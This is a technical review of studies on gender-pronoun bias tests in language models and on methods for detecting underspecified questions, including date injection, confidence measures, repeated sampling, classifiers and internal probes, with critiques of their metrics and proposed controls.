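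Count "she" as +1 and "he" as −1, and let A be the mechanic's pronoun and B the customer's. In order 1, the tester fixes the customer's pronoun in the first sentence and the model fills in the mechanic's in the second. In order 2, the tester fixes the mechanic's pronoun and the model fills in the customer's. The average of A × B is the share of cases in which the pronouns match minus the share in which they differ. The method calculates

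$$\Delta C = \left|\overline{AB}_1 - \overline{AB}_2\right| - \left(\left|\overline{A}_1 - \overline{A}_2\right| + \left|\overline{B}_1 - \overline{B}_2\right|\right)$$

where a bar marks an average and the subscript gives the order. The part in brackets measures how much the rates of "she" for each person change between the two orders. If ΔC is above zero, the amount of matching changes by more than those separate rates can explain, and Kumar and colleagues count the pair as contextual.

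Suppose "he" and "she" are equally common for both people in both orders, so the part in brackets is zero. If the pronouns match in 90% of cases in order 1, the average of A × B is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If they match in 60% of cases in order 2, the average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Then ΔC is 0.6, and the pair counts. If they matched in 90% of cases in both orders, ΔC would be zero and the pair would not count, even though the irrelevant pronoun would have a very strong influence.

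So the 19% to 52% is not the share of pairs in which context matters. Kumar and colleagues conclude that repetition of the earlier pronoun can't explain these cases, but that holds only if the model repeats equally often in both orders. The model in the example only copies the earlier pronoun, more often in one sentence than in the other, yet it passes the threshold.

The percentages have other weaknesses. They include every pair that passed with at least one ordering of the two options, and the order mattered a great deal. For gpt-oss-20b, more than a quarter of pairs passed when the masculine option came first, but only 3% passed when the feminine option came first. The threshold for passing is also zero, so sampling noise can push a pair over it.

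There also seems to be an error in the published formula. The paper's appendix calculates the average of A × B by multiplying the average of A by the average of B. With that formula ΔC can never be positive, because for any numbers between −1 and 1

$$|A_1B_1 - A_2B_2| \le |A_1 - A_2| + |B_1 - B_2|$$

The reported percentages must therefore come from a different calculation, presumably one that keeps the answers after "he" and after "she" separate. The code should show which calculation was used. Until someone checks it, the shifts in the answers themselves are better evidence against invariance than the percentages. The percentages also don't yet justify Kumar and colleagues' suggestion that testers may have to evaluate each context separately in a substantial share of cases.

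### Distraction when the text states the pronoun

Kumar and colleagues' sentences don't determine the pronoun, so one could argue that any small influence is bound to change the answer. *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, by Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, studied the opposite case. Their dataset, RUFF, first establishes a person's pronoun, as in "The accountant had just eaten a big meal so her stomach was full." The model must then choose the pronoun in "The accountant was asked about ____ charges for preparing tax returns." Between these sentences, the researchers put up to five others about a second person with a different pronoun, such as "The taxpayer needed coffee because their day had started very early."

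The study tested 37 models with four sets of pronouns ("he", "she", "they" and the newer "xe"), so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Two people who did a sample of the tasks each scored 99.8%. Without a distracting sentence, all the models did better than chance, and the best reached 95%. Adding one distracting sentence lowered accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points.

The GPT-style models got steadily worse as the researchers added distracting sentences, and Llama-2-70B was right only 37% of the time after five. The BERT-style models did worst after one distracting sentence and then partly recovered, with one still scoring 87% after five. The recovery may not reflect better understanding. Gautam and colleagues point out that the first pronoun in a RUFF text is always the right one, so a model could succeed by choosing it without working out who is who.

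Gautam and colleagues also separated two kinds of error. In a distraction error, the model repeats the second person's pronoun. In a bias error, it returns to the pronoun it preferred when it saw the last sentence alone. The two made up 74% to 93% of the errors they could classify. Distraction was the main cause of error in most models. As the number of sentences grew, distraction rose to just under 85% of errors in the GPT-style models, while the BERT-style models increasingly fell back on their original preference. A test that counts only wrong pronouns would combine the two kinds of error, although only bias errors involve a stereotype or a general preference for "he".

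RUFF suggests that McMilin's detector may raise false alarms on longer inputs. The detector assumes that when the text settles the answer, changing irrelevant details won't affect the model's response, but in RUFF, irrelevant text changed such responses substantially. Adding a year is a much milder change than adding a sentence with a competing pronoun, so the false-alarm rate could be much lower than RUFF's results imply. But a request that mentions several people may already contain such sentences, which make the model less certain and its answer more likely to change when a year is added.

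The models in RUFF are old, none newer than Llama 2. *Do They Understand Them?* (Tang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and three other models on a related task, where the text declares a person's pronouns and the model has to use them. It reports notable improvements over earlier studies, especially for "he", "she" and "they". But its tasks have no distracting sentences, so the results don't show whether newer models have overcome the weakness RUFF found. Kumar and colleagues tested somewhat newer models than RUFF did, but all have fewer than 25 billion parameters. The largest current models could well do better on both of these tests.

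### Prompts that look like a bias test

Text around a question can also suggest the question's purpose. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* tests this on six open models, using prompts about a person with some physical attribute, such as long hair. The researchers varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it contained an instruction. For example, one version begins "The word that immediately comes to mind", and its counterpart replaces "word" with "gendered pronoun". They used four kinds of task, from free continuation to multiple choice, some of which make no sense without an instruction.

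They measured the effect by the distance between the pronoun probabilities under two versions of a prompt:

$$\text{distance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{g} \left|P_1(g) - P_2(g)\right|$$

where g runs over "he", "she" and "they". Suppose a model gives these pronouns 60%, 30% and 10% with a plain prompt, and 25%, 30% and 45% when the prompt mentions gender. The differences are 0.35, 0 and 0.35, and half their sum is 0.35. In other words, 35% of the probability has moved from one pronoun to another. A distance of 0 means no change and 1 means a complete change.

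For most of the models, the distance averaged about 0.5 over all comparisons. Mentioning gender had a stronger effect than adding an instruction, with distances of around 0.6, except in Llama-3.1-8B, where it had little effect. The researchers take an average of 0.5 to mean that the pronoun changed in roughly half of the cases. The same average could also arise if half of the probability moved in every case and the preferred pronoun often stayed the same.

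Prompts that looked more like a bias test consistently led to more "they" and less "he", while the effect on "she" varied between models. Only 1.5% of answers that began with "they" went on to state a gender, so "they" seldom just delayed a gendered answer. Counting the pronouns that the models chose gave larger shifts than comparing probabilities, because a small change can reverse the choice when the probabilities are nearly equal.

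Part of the increase in "they" could come from the prompts. In the multiple-choice task, the published version that mentions gender includes "They" as an option, while the plain version includes "She" instead. Some of the other changes alter the question as well as the text around it. Inferring a person's gender is a different task from continuing a description, so even an invariant model could reasonably answer the two prompts differently.

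A second experiment avoids most of this objection. The researchers put the words "Gender Bias Test:" in front of each question in an existing test, which asks, for example, whether women or men prefer a certain subject of study. The bias score of the largest Flan-T5 model fell from 0.80 to 0.19 on one set of questions, and a smaller version's score went from 0.42 to −0.10, reversing the direction of the bias. The researchers think it is enough of an explanation that typical bias tests look different from ordinary text and that models learned to respond differently to each. They don't claim that the models know they are being tested.

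The phrase "gendered pronoun" in McMilin's prompts is this kind of cue. It is the same for every year, so it can't create a slope by itself, but it can change a slope's size by different amounts in different models.

### How the result depends on the form of the pronoun

Results can also change with the grammar of the test sentence. *WinoPron* corrects several faults in the Winogender sentences. Of the original 120 templates, 89 have a subject pronoun ("she"), 27 a possessive ("her shift") and only 4 an object pronoun ("told her"). WinoPron has 120 of each. It also fixes typos and sentence pairs that should have been identical up to the pronoun but weren't, and it rewrites the 17% of templates whose verb didn't work with "they".

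Nine systems for pronoun resolution scored about 10 points lower on average on WinoPron's new sentences than on the old ones. Inflated old scores don't explain the whole drop, because WinoPron also adds the rare pronoun "xe" and many more object pronouns, and every system scored lowest on object pronouns. The Flan-T5 version that scored best on WinoPron resolved 94% of subject pronouns but only 82% of object pronouns.

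The direction of bias also differed between forms of the same pronoun. For SpanBERT-large, a relative of BERT, none of the occupations that showed a bias with "she" also showed one with "her" as an object. SpanBERT-base tended to link "them" to a manager but tended not to link "their" to one. Each occupation has only one pair of templates per form, so some of this disagreement could come from the particular sentences. Even then, a result for one occupation would reveal little about how the model handles other sentences.

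McMilin's extended test set has the same imbalance between subject and object pronouns as the original. With four versions of each template, only about 16 of its 480 sentences have an object pronoun, so the published accuracies mostly reflect performance on subject pronouns. Her sentences about teenagers use only subject pronouns.

None of these experiments measured whether a score on a pronoun test predicts how a model treats people in ordinary use. Gautam and colleagues, citing a 2021 paper by Goldfarb-Tarrant and others, warn that associations measured without context may not match a model's pronoun use in context. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether the effects they found carry over to richer settings, and *WinoPron* recommends realistic evaluation alongside controlled sentences. Until a study shows that a particular test predicts ordinary use, a low bias score on it is a poor reason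 to expect fair treatment in, say, reference letters.

### The missing control in date injection

If many kinds of irrelevant text can change a model's choice of pronoun, a change after adding a date might have little to do with dates. McMilin's metric compares two versions of a sentence that both begin with a year, so the presence of extra words alone can't explain the difference. But she reports no comparison in which one neutral phrase replaces another, so we don't know how much an irrelevant change in wording would have affected the pronoun.

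The sentences that state the person's gender are a partial control. They were given the same years, and in some models their pronoun probabilities mostly stayed the same. This shows that changing the year doesn't shift every pronoun, but it doesn't show that the model links years to gender, because a nearly certain answer is harder to shift by any means. Suppose that swapping two meaningless phrases raises the log odds of "she" by 0.2. A probability of 50% rises to 55%, a change ten times McMilin's threshold for a flag, but a probability of 99.9% rises by only 0.02 percentage points. A model with no link between dates and gender would then show the pattern her hypothesis predicts, with a shift in the sentence that leaves gender open and almost none in the sentence that states it.

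A better control would give the model several kinds of pairs:

| Early version begins | Late version begins | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| In 1901, | In 2016, | The year |
| In room 1901, | In room 2016, | The same digits, but not as a date |
| On a Tuesday, | On a Thursday, | A time that belongs to no period |

For each sentence, the tester would record the change in ln(p(she)/p(he)) between the two versions, keeping the sign. If changing the year moves the female share from 30% to 50%, the log odds rise by 0.85. If changing the room number moves it from 30% to 34%, they rise by 0.18, so the digits alone don't explain the remaining 0.66. A single neutral pair could be unrepresentative, so the tester should use a few dozen and check whether the change between years falls outside the usual range for neutral pairs. A model may also read "1901" as a year even after "room", so some of the neutral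 pairs should avoid such numbers.

The same control would show whether the detector depends on a spurious association. If room numbers or weekdays separated settled from unsettled sentences as well as years do, the detector would work, but not for the reason McMilin gives. Developers could then use neutral phrases for other questions without first finding a spurious association.

#### Whether a consistent slope answers the objection

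McMilin could reply that her first method uses 30 dates, not two, and that the probability of "she" tends to rise with the year. Arbitrary sensitivity to wording should raise the probability for some dates and lower it for others, regardless of their order. If the 30 averages were independent noise, their correlation with the year would fall outside ±0.36 only 5% of the time. Similar slopes in BERT, RoBERTa and several GPT models make a chance trend even less likely.

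This reply works against the explanation that the results are pure noise, but the 30 dates aren't independent. They all begin with 18, 19 or 20, and a model may treat years with the same first two digits alike. In the extreme case, there are only three separate values, one per century, and three arbitrary values would be in the predicted order by chance one time in six. Agreement between models with different vocabularies and training texts makes this explanation less plausible, but a run with "room 1801" to "room 2001" would test it directly. Even a slope that appears only when the numbers are used as years could come from something else that changes with the year, such as how well the verb tense fits.

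The reply doesn't work for the detector, because the detector compares only two years and ignores the direction of the change. Using several years and recording the direction would make it less sensitive to random shifts, but would require more queries.

A consistent slope in isolated sentences also doesn't show that the link holds in longer text. A tester could put a sentence such as "The neighbour had lost her keys" before each of McMilin's 3,000 sentences, repeat the test with "his", and compare the slopes in log odds with the original ones. If they stayed about the same, the date link would be a fairly stable property of the model. If they disappeared, as most of the stereotype correlations did in Kumar and colleagues' experiment, the published slopes would describe little more than how the model completes isolated sentences.

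## Confidence, repeated sampling and direct questions as warning signs

Date injection needs a word that shifts the model's answer without affecting the correct one, and for most questions nobody has found such a word. Other detectors don't need one, but they assume that the model's output will show uncertainty when a question has no settled answer. The model might spread its probability over several options, give different answers when the question is repeated, or report low confidence. This assumption is reasonable for a sentence in which the model gives "he" and "she" equal probability. It is less safe when a spurious correlation makes one answer far more likely than the others, because the model can then give an unfounded answer with little sign of uncertainty.

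### Measures of doubt

Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability at one position in the text:

$$H = -\sum_w p(w)\ln p(w)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and 0.693 nats when two tokens have half each. Perplexity, a related measure, is the exponential of the average loss per token, so an answer whose tokens each had a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2. Both can rise for harmless reasons. For example, a model asked where a meeting took place may split all its probability between "Paris" and "In Paris", which mean the same thing.

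Agreement among repeated answers avoids this problem if the tester groups the answers by meaning. The tester asks the same question, for example, ten times and calculates the share of the most common answer. This works without token probabilities but takes ten times as many model calls. Self-rated confidence needs only one call, because the tester asks the model to include a score with its answer, such as a number from 1 to 5. But the score is also generated text, and it may not match the model's probabilities.

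A tester can also give the question to a second model and ask whether any information is missing. This can detect underspecification even when the answering model shows no doubt, but only if the second model notices what is missing.

The table shows what entropy and agreement look like when there are only two possible answers.

| Probability of the likelier answer | Entropy (nats) | Chance that ten answers all agree |
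|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.2% |
| 70% | 0.611 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 0.325 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.056 | 90% |

If a model gives "he" a probability of 99% for a plumber because of a stereotype, ten sampled answers will all agree about nine times in ten. The same is true if the model gives 99% because the sentence describes the plumber as male, so neither confidence nor repeated sampling can distinguish the two cases.

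### The surname experiment

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how such measures perform with a correlation of adjustable strength. They generated profiles of 20,000 invented people, each with a date of birth, birth city, university, major, employer and employer's city. They trained GPT-2-style models on texts about 10,000 of these people, using 50 text templates for each, and then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about 5,000 of them.

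Each surname was associated with particular attribute values, much as surnames ending in "-kov" suggest a Russian birthplace. With probability ρ, a person got the value associated with their surname, and otherwise they got a random one. At ρ = 0 the surname gave no information about the attribute, and at ρ = 0.9 it predicted the attribute correctly for slightly more than 90% of people.

To test the detectors, Wang and colleagues asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 people from the training data, and of new people they invented by changing the middle names. The models had no information about the invented people, so any city they gave for them was a hallucination, a plausible answer without a factual basis. The detectors had to distinguish these answers from the ones about people in the training data. The detectors included perplexity, two forms of token entropy, and classifiers that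 use the network's internal activity.

Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but performance fell sharply as ρ rose, and at ρ = 0.9 most were no longer reliable. The same happened with SmolLM2, an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained further on the invented profiles. In another version of the experiment, they tied an attribute to the question's wording instead of the surname. Perplexity separated the groups almost perfectly without this link but did badly when the link was strong.

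A rough calculation shows why the task gets harder. Suppose there are 200 possible birth cities. At ρ = 0, an ideal model would give each city a probability of 0.5% for a person it has never encountered, for an entropy of 5.3 nats. At ρ = 0.9, it would give the surname's city about 90%, and the entropy would fall to 0.85 nats. For a person the model remembers perfectly, the entropy is zero in both cases. The entropy gap between remembered and unfamiliar people therefore shrinks from 5.3 to 0.85 nats. Real models aren't perfectly certain about the people in their training data, so the entropies for the two groups can easily overlap.

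#### Refusal training and model size

Developers sometimes train a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the facts. Wang and colleagues did this with examples about unfamiliar people. They used the same distribution of names for unfamiliar and familiar people, so the models couldn't learn to refuse just because a name looked unusual.

As ρ rose, the models refused less often when asked about 5,000 unfamiliar people and gave fewer correct answers about 5,000 familiar ones. Refusals about familiar people are scored as incorrect, so needless refusals may account for part of the drop in correct answers. Both declines would make sense if the models had trouble telling familiar people from unfamiliar ones.

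Models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters showed the same pattern, so size didn't help within this range. The controlled experiment doesn't cover current commercial models, which are probably much larger.

#### Whether a confident guess is an error

In this invented population, the surname is good evidence. If the researchers created another 1,000 people with ρ = 0.9, predicting from surnames alone would give the right answer for slightly more than 900 of them. The detectors' main failure is therefore that they don't separate recalled facts from inferences. As with "nurse" and "she", such an inference can help estimate something about a group but isn't a proper basis for a claim about one person.

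The same point applies to a mathematical result in the paper. Wang and colleagues consider data in which 99% of the points in one region have the same label, either +1 or −1, while labels elsewhere are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average label in a mostly positive region is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. They treat the size of a prediction as its confidence, and prove that certain methods that predict from similar examples approach a confidence of 0.98 throughout the patterned region as the data grow. This holds even for points outside the training data and for methods that fit every training example exactly. A threshold below 0.98 would therefore let all of these predictions through.

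A method that only memorises its examples avoids this problem, but it can't generalise. The proof is a good explanation of why confidence doesn't distinguish memory from inference. But its definition of hallucination includes confident predictions about new points, even though 99% of such predictions in the patterned region would be correct. Its extension to language models relies on a theory of extremely wide networks, so it is at best a rough guide to real networks.

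### Co-occurrence in GPT-5 and open models

Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and three open models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Nobody can set ρ for real training text, so they used Wikipedia as a stand-in. They asked each question ten times, took the most common answer, and measured how closely its names were connected with those in the question:

$$J = \frac{\text{articles that mention both}}{\text{articles that mention either}}$$

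If 30 articles mention both a university and a town, 100 mention only the university and 170 only the town, J is 30/300, or 0.1.

They sorted the answers into five groups by J. Self-rated confidence and agreement both increased with J. They also tested the detectors from the surname experiment on two of the open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. All the detectors got worse as J increased, and most did barely better than chance in the highest group. GPT-5's interface didn't allow these tests, so its results cover only confidence and agreement.

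A link with a high J can be genuine. Paris and France appear together in many articles because Paris is in France, and a model has good reason to be confident of that. The confidence averages seem to combine right and wrong answers, so part of the increase may be justified. The detectors' decline is stronger evidence because it concerns how well they separate right answers from wrong ones within each group. But the groups may also differ in other ways, such as question topic.

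One example asks which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but a model answered "Association for Computing Machinery". The phrase "computer scientist" has a J of 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one. Adve's name also appears somewhat more often with the wrong society (0.0006 against 0.0002), so it could also have contributed to the error. The question gives her name and the year, which determine the answer, so this looks like a shortcut rather than an unspecified task.

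### Programs that all behave alike

Agreement is easier to measure for code, because a tester can run the programs and compare their outputs. Some tools write several programs for one request and ask the user a question only if the programs behave differently. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) tested whether incomplete requests produce different programs.

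In one of their examples, the task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly wrote programs that return the largest number, whether whole or decimal. The task's author wanted the largest whole number, but the request doesn't specify whole numbers.

They gave three models three versions of MBPP, a set of 378 short Python tasks. Other researchers had made the tasks in these versions ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. The third column of the table gives the range across these models and versions. The last column, calculated from their formula, shows how much probability other behaviours could still have if all the programs agree.

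| Programs per task | Cost of 378 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks where all programs behaved alike | Possible probability of other behaviours (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $6.52 | 79.1% to 89.7% | Up to 45% |
| 10 | $13.04 | 50.3% to 73.0% | Up to 26% |
| 25 | $32.60 | 23.8% to 61.6% | Up to 11% |
| 300 | Over $391 | Not tested | Up to 1% |

With ten programs, sampling gave no warning for at least half of the tasks. The last column comes from solving (1 − ε)^k = 0.05, where k is the number of programs and ε is the total probability of all other behaviours. Ten identical results are therefore weak evidence that the model has only one interpretation.

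Agreement is harmless if the programs follow the interpretation the user wanted. But in 23% to 55% of the altered MBPP tasks, all ten programs behaved the same way and none passed the original tests, compared with roughly 10% of the original tasks. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 helped a little, reducing GPT-4.1-mini's rate of such unanimous failures on the original MBPP tasks from 15.1% to 10.3%.

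Unanimous failures can also have causes other than missing information. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder programming problems, they occurred in 18% to 32% of the original tasks, and removing information hardly changed the rate. Disagreement is still a useful warning, since the programs differed more on average when the requests were underspecified, but agreement is much less informative because a model can make the same mistake every time.

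Richter and Papadakis also simulated a tool that generates a question whenever GPT-4.1-mini's programs differ. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the share of correct programs rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still well below the 75.8% for the original descriptions. The questions can cover only differences among the generated programs. If the programs all share the same misreading, the tool generates no question, and if they differ only in a rare special case, the question is about that case instead of the misreading.

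### Asking a second model whether the question is complete

A classifier can flag an underspecified question without using any answers. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) prompted ten open models to label questions as fully specified or underspecified. The underspecified category covers both ambiguous and incomplete questions, including those with missing parts ("what's the capital?"), names with several possible referents ("the Giants"), unclear perspectives, or words such as "best" with no stated standard.

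The most accurate model was Qwen3-4B, which beat larger Qwen3 models. It correctly labelled 71% of 855 questions, where guessing would get about half right, and 77% of another 150 that an expert had checked. The researchers chose Qwen3-4B for its results on these same questions, so its accuracy on new ones may be slightly lower. The 77% also has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, because it is based on only 150 questions.

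They then applied the classifier to four widely used sets of factual questions. It labelled 15.9% of the TriviaQA sample and 53.4% of FRAMES as underspecified, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower on the flagged questions in every set.

These shares are poor estimates of how many questions are really underspecified, because the classifier can wrongly flag complete questions. It flagged less than 23% of TriviaQA, so its false-alarm rate there must have been below 23%, but the exact rate can't be worked out from the published accuracy. Some flagged questions also seem difficult rather than incomplete. One asks who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a Hungarian composer born in 1811. The classifier flagged it because the cause of death is disputed, which is a problem with the historical record, not the question's wording.

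Huang and colleagues also had a model rewrite the flagged questions to make them complete. On questions from Natural Questions, which come from real searches, GPT-4o's score for matching the expected answer rose from 37.0% to 57.3%. Gemini's score on TriviaQA fell slightly, from 76.0% to 74.4%. The rewriting model could see the correct answers, so some of the gains may come from hints in the new questions. The researchers found little overlap in wording between the new questions and the answers, but this doesn't rule out hints phrased in other words.

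### Research agents given incomplete questions

If models reliably recognised missing information, users could rely on them to ask for it. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, tested this with research agents, which search the web, read documents and write long reports with sources. From the chat logs of three junior researchers, they identified three kinds of information that people often leave out: the scope of the question, precise technical terms, and preferences about the answer. They removed these from the questions in three existing test sets and gave both the original and edited questions to three agents.

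Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each report on how well it met the needs expressed in the complete question. When all three kinds of information were missing, the average score fell by about a quarter to two thirds, depending on the agent and test set. The largest fall was from 0.610 to 0.215, or 64.8%. The paper reports the smallest as 25.8%, although its rounded averages of 0.524 and 0.377 imply 28%.

The agents asked for clarification in only 0.2% to 18.1% of these runs. In most of the others, they showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Some stated an assumption and continued, but their reports often lost more quality than reports that mentioned no gap. Wen and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents noticed mainly the more serious omissions.

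Scores were almost certain to fall, because the judge compared the reports with details the agents had never received. The drop measures how much the missing information mattered, and doesn't mean the agents reasoned badly. The agents rarely asked questions, which is better evidence against relying on an agent to warn that information is missing.

Checking the sources wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the share of cited documents that supported the agents' claims didn't change significantly. One question concerned inhaled tranexamic acid for bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question didn't mention the operation, the agent's report shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Such a report could be accurate and well sourced but still useless to a throat surgeon.

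### Signals inside the network

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether a question can be answered. It requires access to the model's internals, so it isn't a black-box test. The usual measure of its quality is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random unanswerable question above a random answerable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

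Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained probes on six open models. The probes averaged 0.94 to 0.98 on single questions of the kind used in training. They also carried over fairly well between two sets of maths problems with missing information (0.77 to 0.97) and between two sets of questions about a passage that lacked the answer (0.77 to 0.90).

They tested four of the six models on 423 conversations they had built, in which the user reveals the conditions of a task one message at a time. They labelled each point in a conversation as answerable or not yet answerable. In three of these models, probes trained on single questions scored only 0.20 to 0.55 at the middle and later layers, where they had worked best before. A score below 0.5 means the ranking was wrong more often than right.

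Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached about 0.93, but later messages are more likely to complete the task, so much of this could come from position alone. Among points at the same message number, the probes averaged 0.79 to 0.81. A classifier that used only the words in the user's messages got 0.79. For these conversations, reading the model's internals offered almost no advantage over a much simpler black-box method.

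Kamiński and colleagues also used the probes to decide when a model should ask a question. When the probes triggered a question, they were right 74% to 88% of the time, compared with 54% to 58% for random timing. Yet the finished answers were significantly better than those from ordinary generation in only two of the four models, and were worse in one. Perfect knowledge of which points were answerable would have raised success by at most 8 percentage points. Repeating all the user's messages to the model before its final answer worked better than the probes in all four models, and clearly better in two. A better detector would therefore have helped less than better use of the information the models received.

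### How the detectors compare

| Detector | Access needed | Cost per question | What it assumes | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Token probabilities | Almost nothing extra | Doubt spreads probability over several tokens | A strong spurious correlation |
| Agreement | Answers | Ten or more calls | Different interpretations produce different answers | The same misreading in every sample |
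| Self-rated confidence | Answers | A few extra words | The score reflects the chance of being right | An association that also raises the score |
| Second model as classifier | The question | One extra call | The second model notices the gap | A gap it fills in itself, or a hard question that looks incomplete |
| Hidden-state probe | Network internals and labelled examples | Little extra after training | The signal carries over to new kinds of input | A change from single questions to conversations |
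| Date injection | Token probabilities, or many samples | Two calls, plus one for the answer | The year shifts only unsettled answers | A weak date link, a near-certain stereotype, or an answer that depends on the year |

The table omits accuracy because the studies used different questions and metrics. For example, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 with date injection on sentences about occupations, which doesn't show that date injection is better than a classifier with 77% accuracy on general questions.

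A developer could also combine the methods, checking token entropy on every request and sampling repeatedly only where a mistake would be serious. But entropy and agreement between samples both depend on the answering model's probabilities, so a strong spurious association can cause both to miss the same error.

### What a known spurious correlation can reveal

A confidence measure describes the output for one input, whereas changing a word in the input shows what the output depends on. In the earlier example of invented people, with ρ = 0.9 and 200 cities, a model that relies on the surname gives one city about 90%, which looks like a fairly confident answer. If the tester substitutes a surname associated with another city, an ideal model's probability for the first city falls to 0.05%. A stronger correlation makes the missing knowledge harder to detect with a confidence measure but increases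 the effect of the substitution.

Surnames help identify people, though, so a question with a new surname is about someone else, and its correct answer may be different. A useful edit must leave the correct answer unchanged. In the question about Adve, a tester could delete "computer scientist", because her name still identifies her. If the model then named a different society, its first answer probably depended on her profession.

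The tester has to suspect the link between computer scientists and the Association for Computing Machinery to choose that phrase. Deleting each phrase in turn might uncover an unknown link, but a question with ten phrases would need ten more calls, and some of the phrases would be necessary to identify the answer. McMilin could choose years because she already had a reason to expect a link between dates and pronouns. Confidence measures don't require the tester to suspect a particular link, so they apply to far more questions.

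The date link is also much weaker than the surname link, so date injection may not detect anything that confidence misses. For the ideal learner described earlier, changing the year multiplies the odds of "she" by the same factor whether or not the sentence states the person's gender. The size of the shift therefore depends only on the initial probability, and the second call to the model adds no information. Date injection is better than a confidence measure only if a model relies less on the year when the sentence states the gender.

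Comparing the changes in log odds with and without a stated gender would show whether they differ in a real model. If they are equal, a tester could get the same warning from the probability of "she", with one call instead of two.
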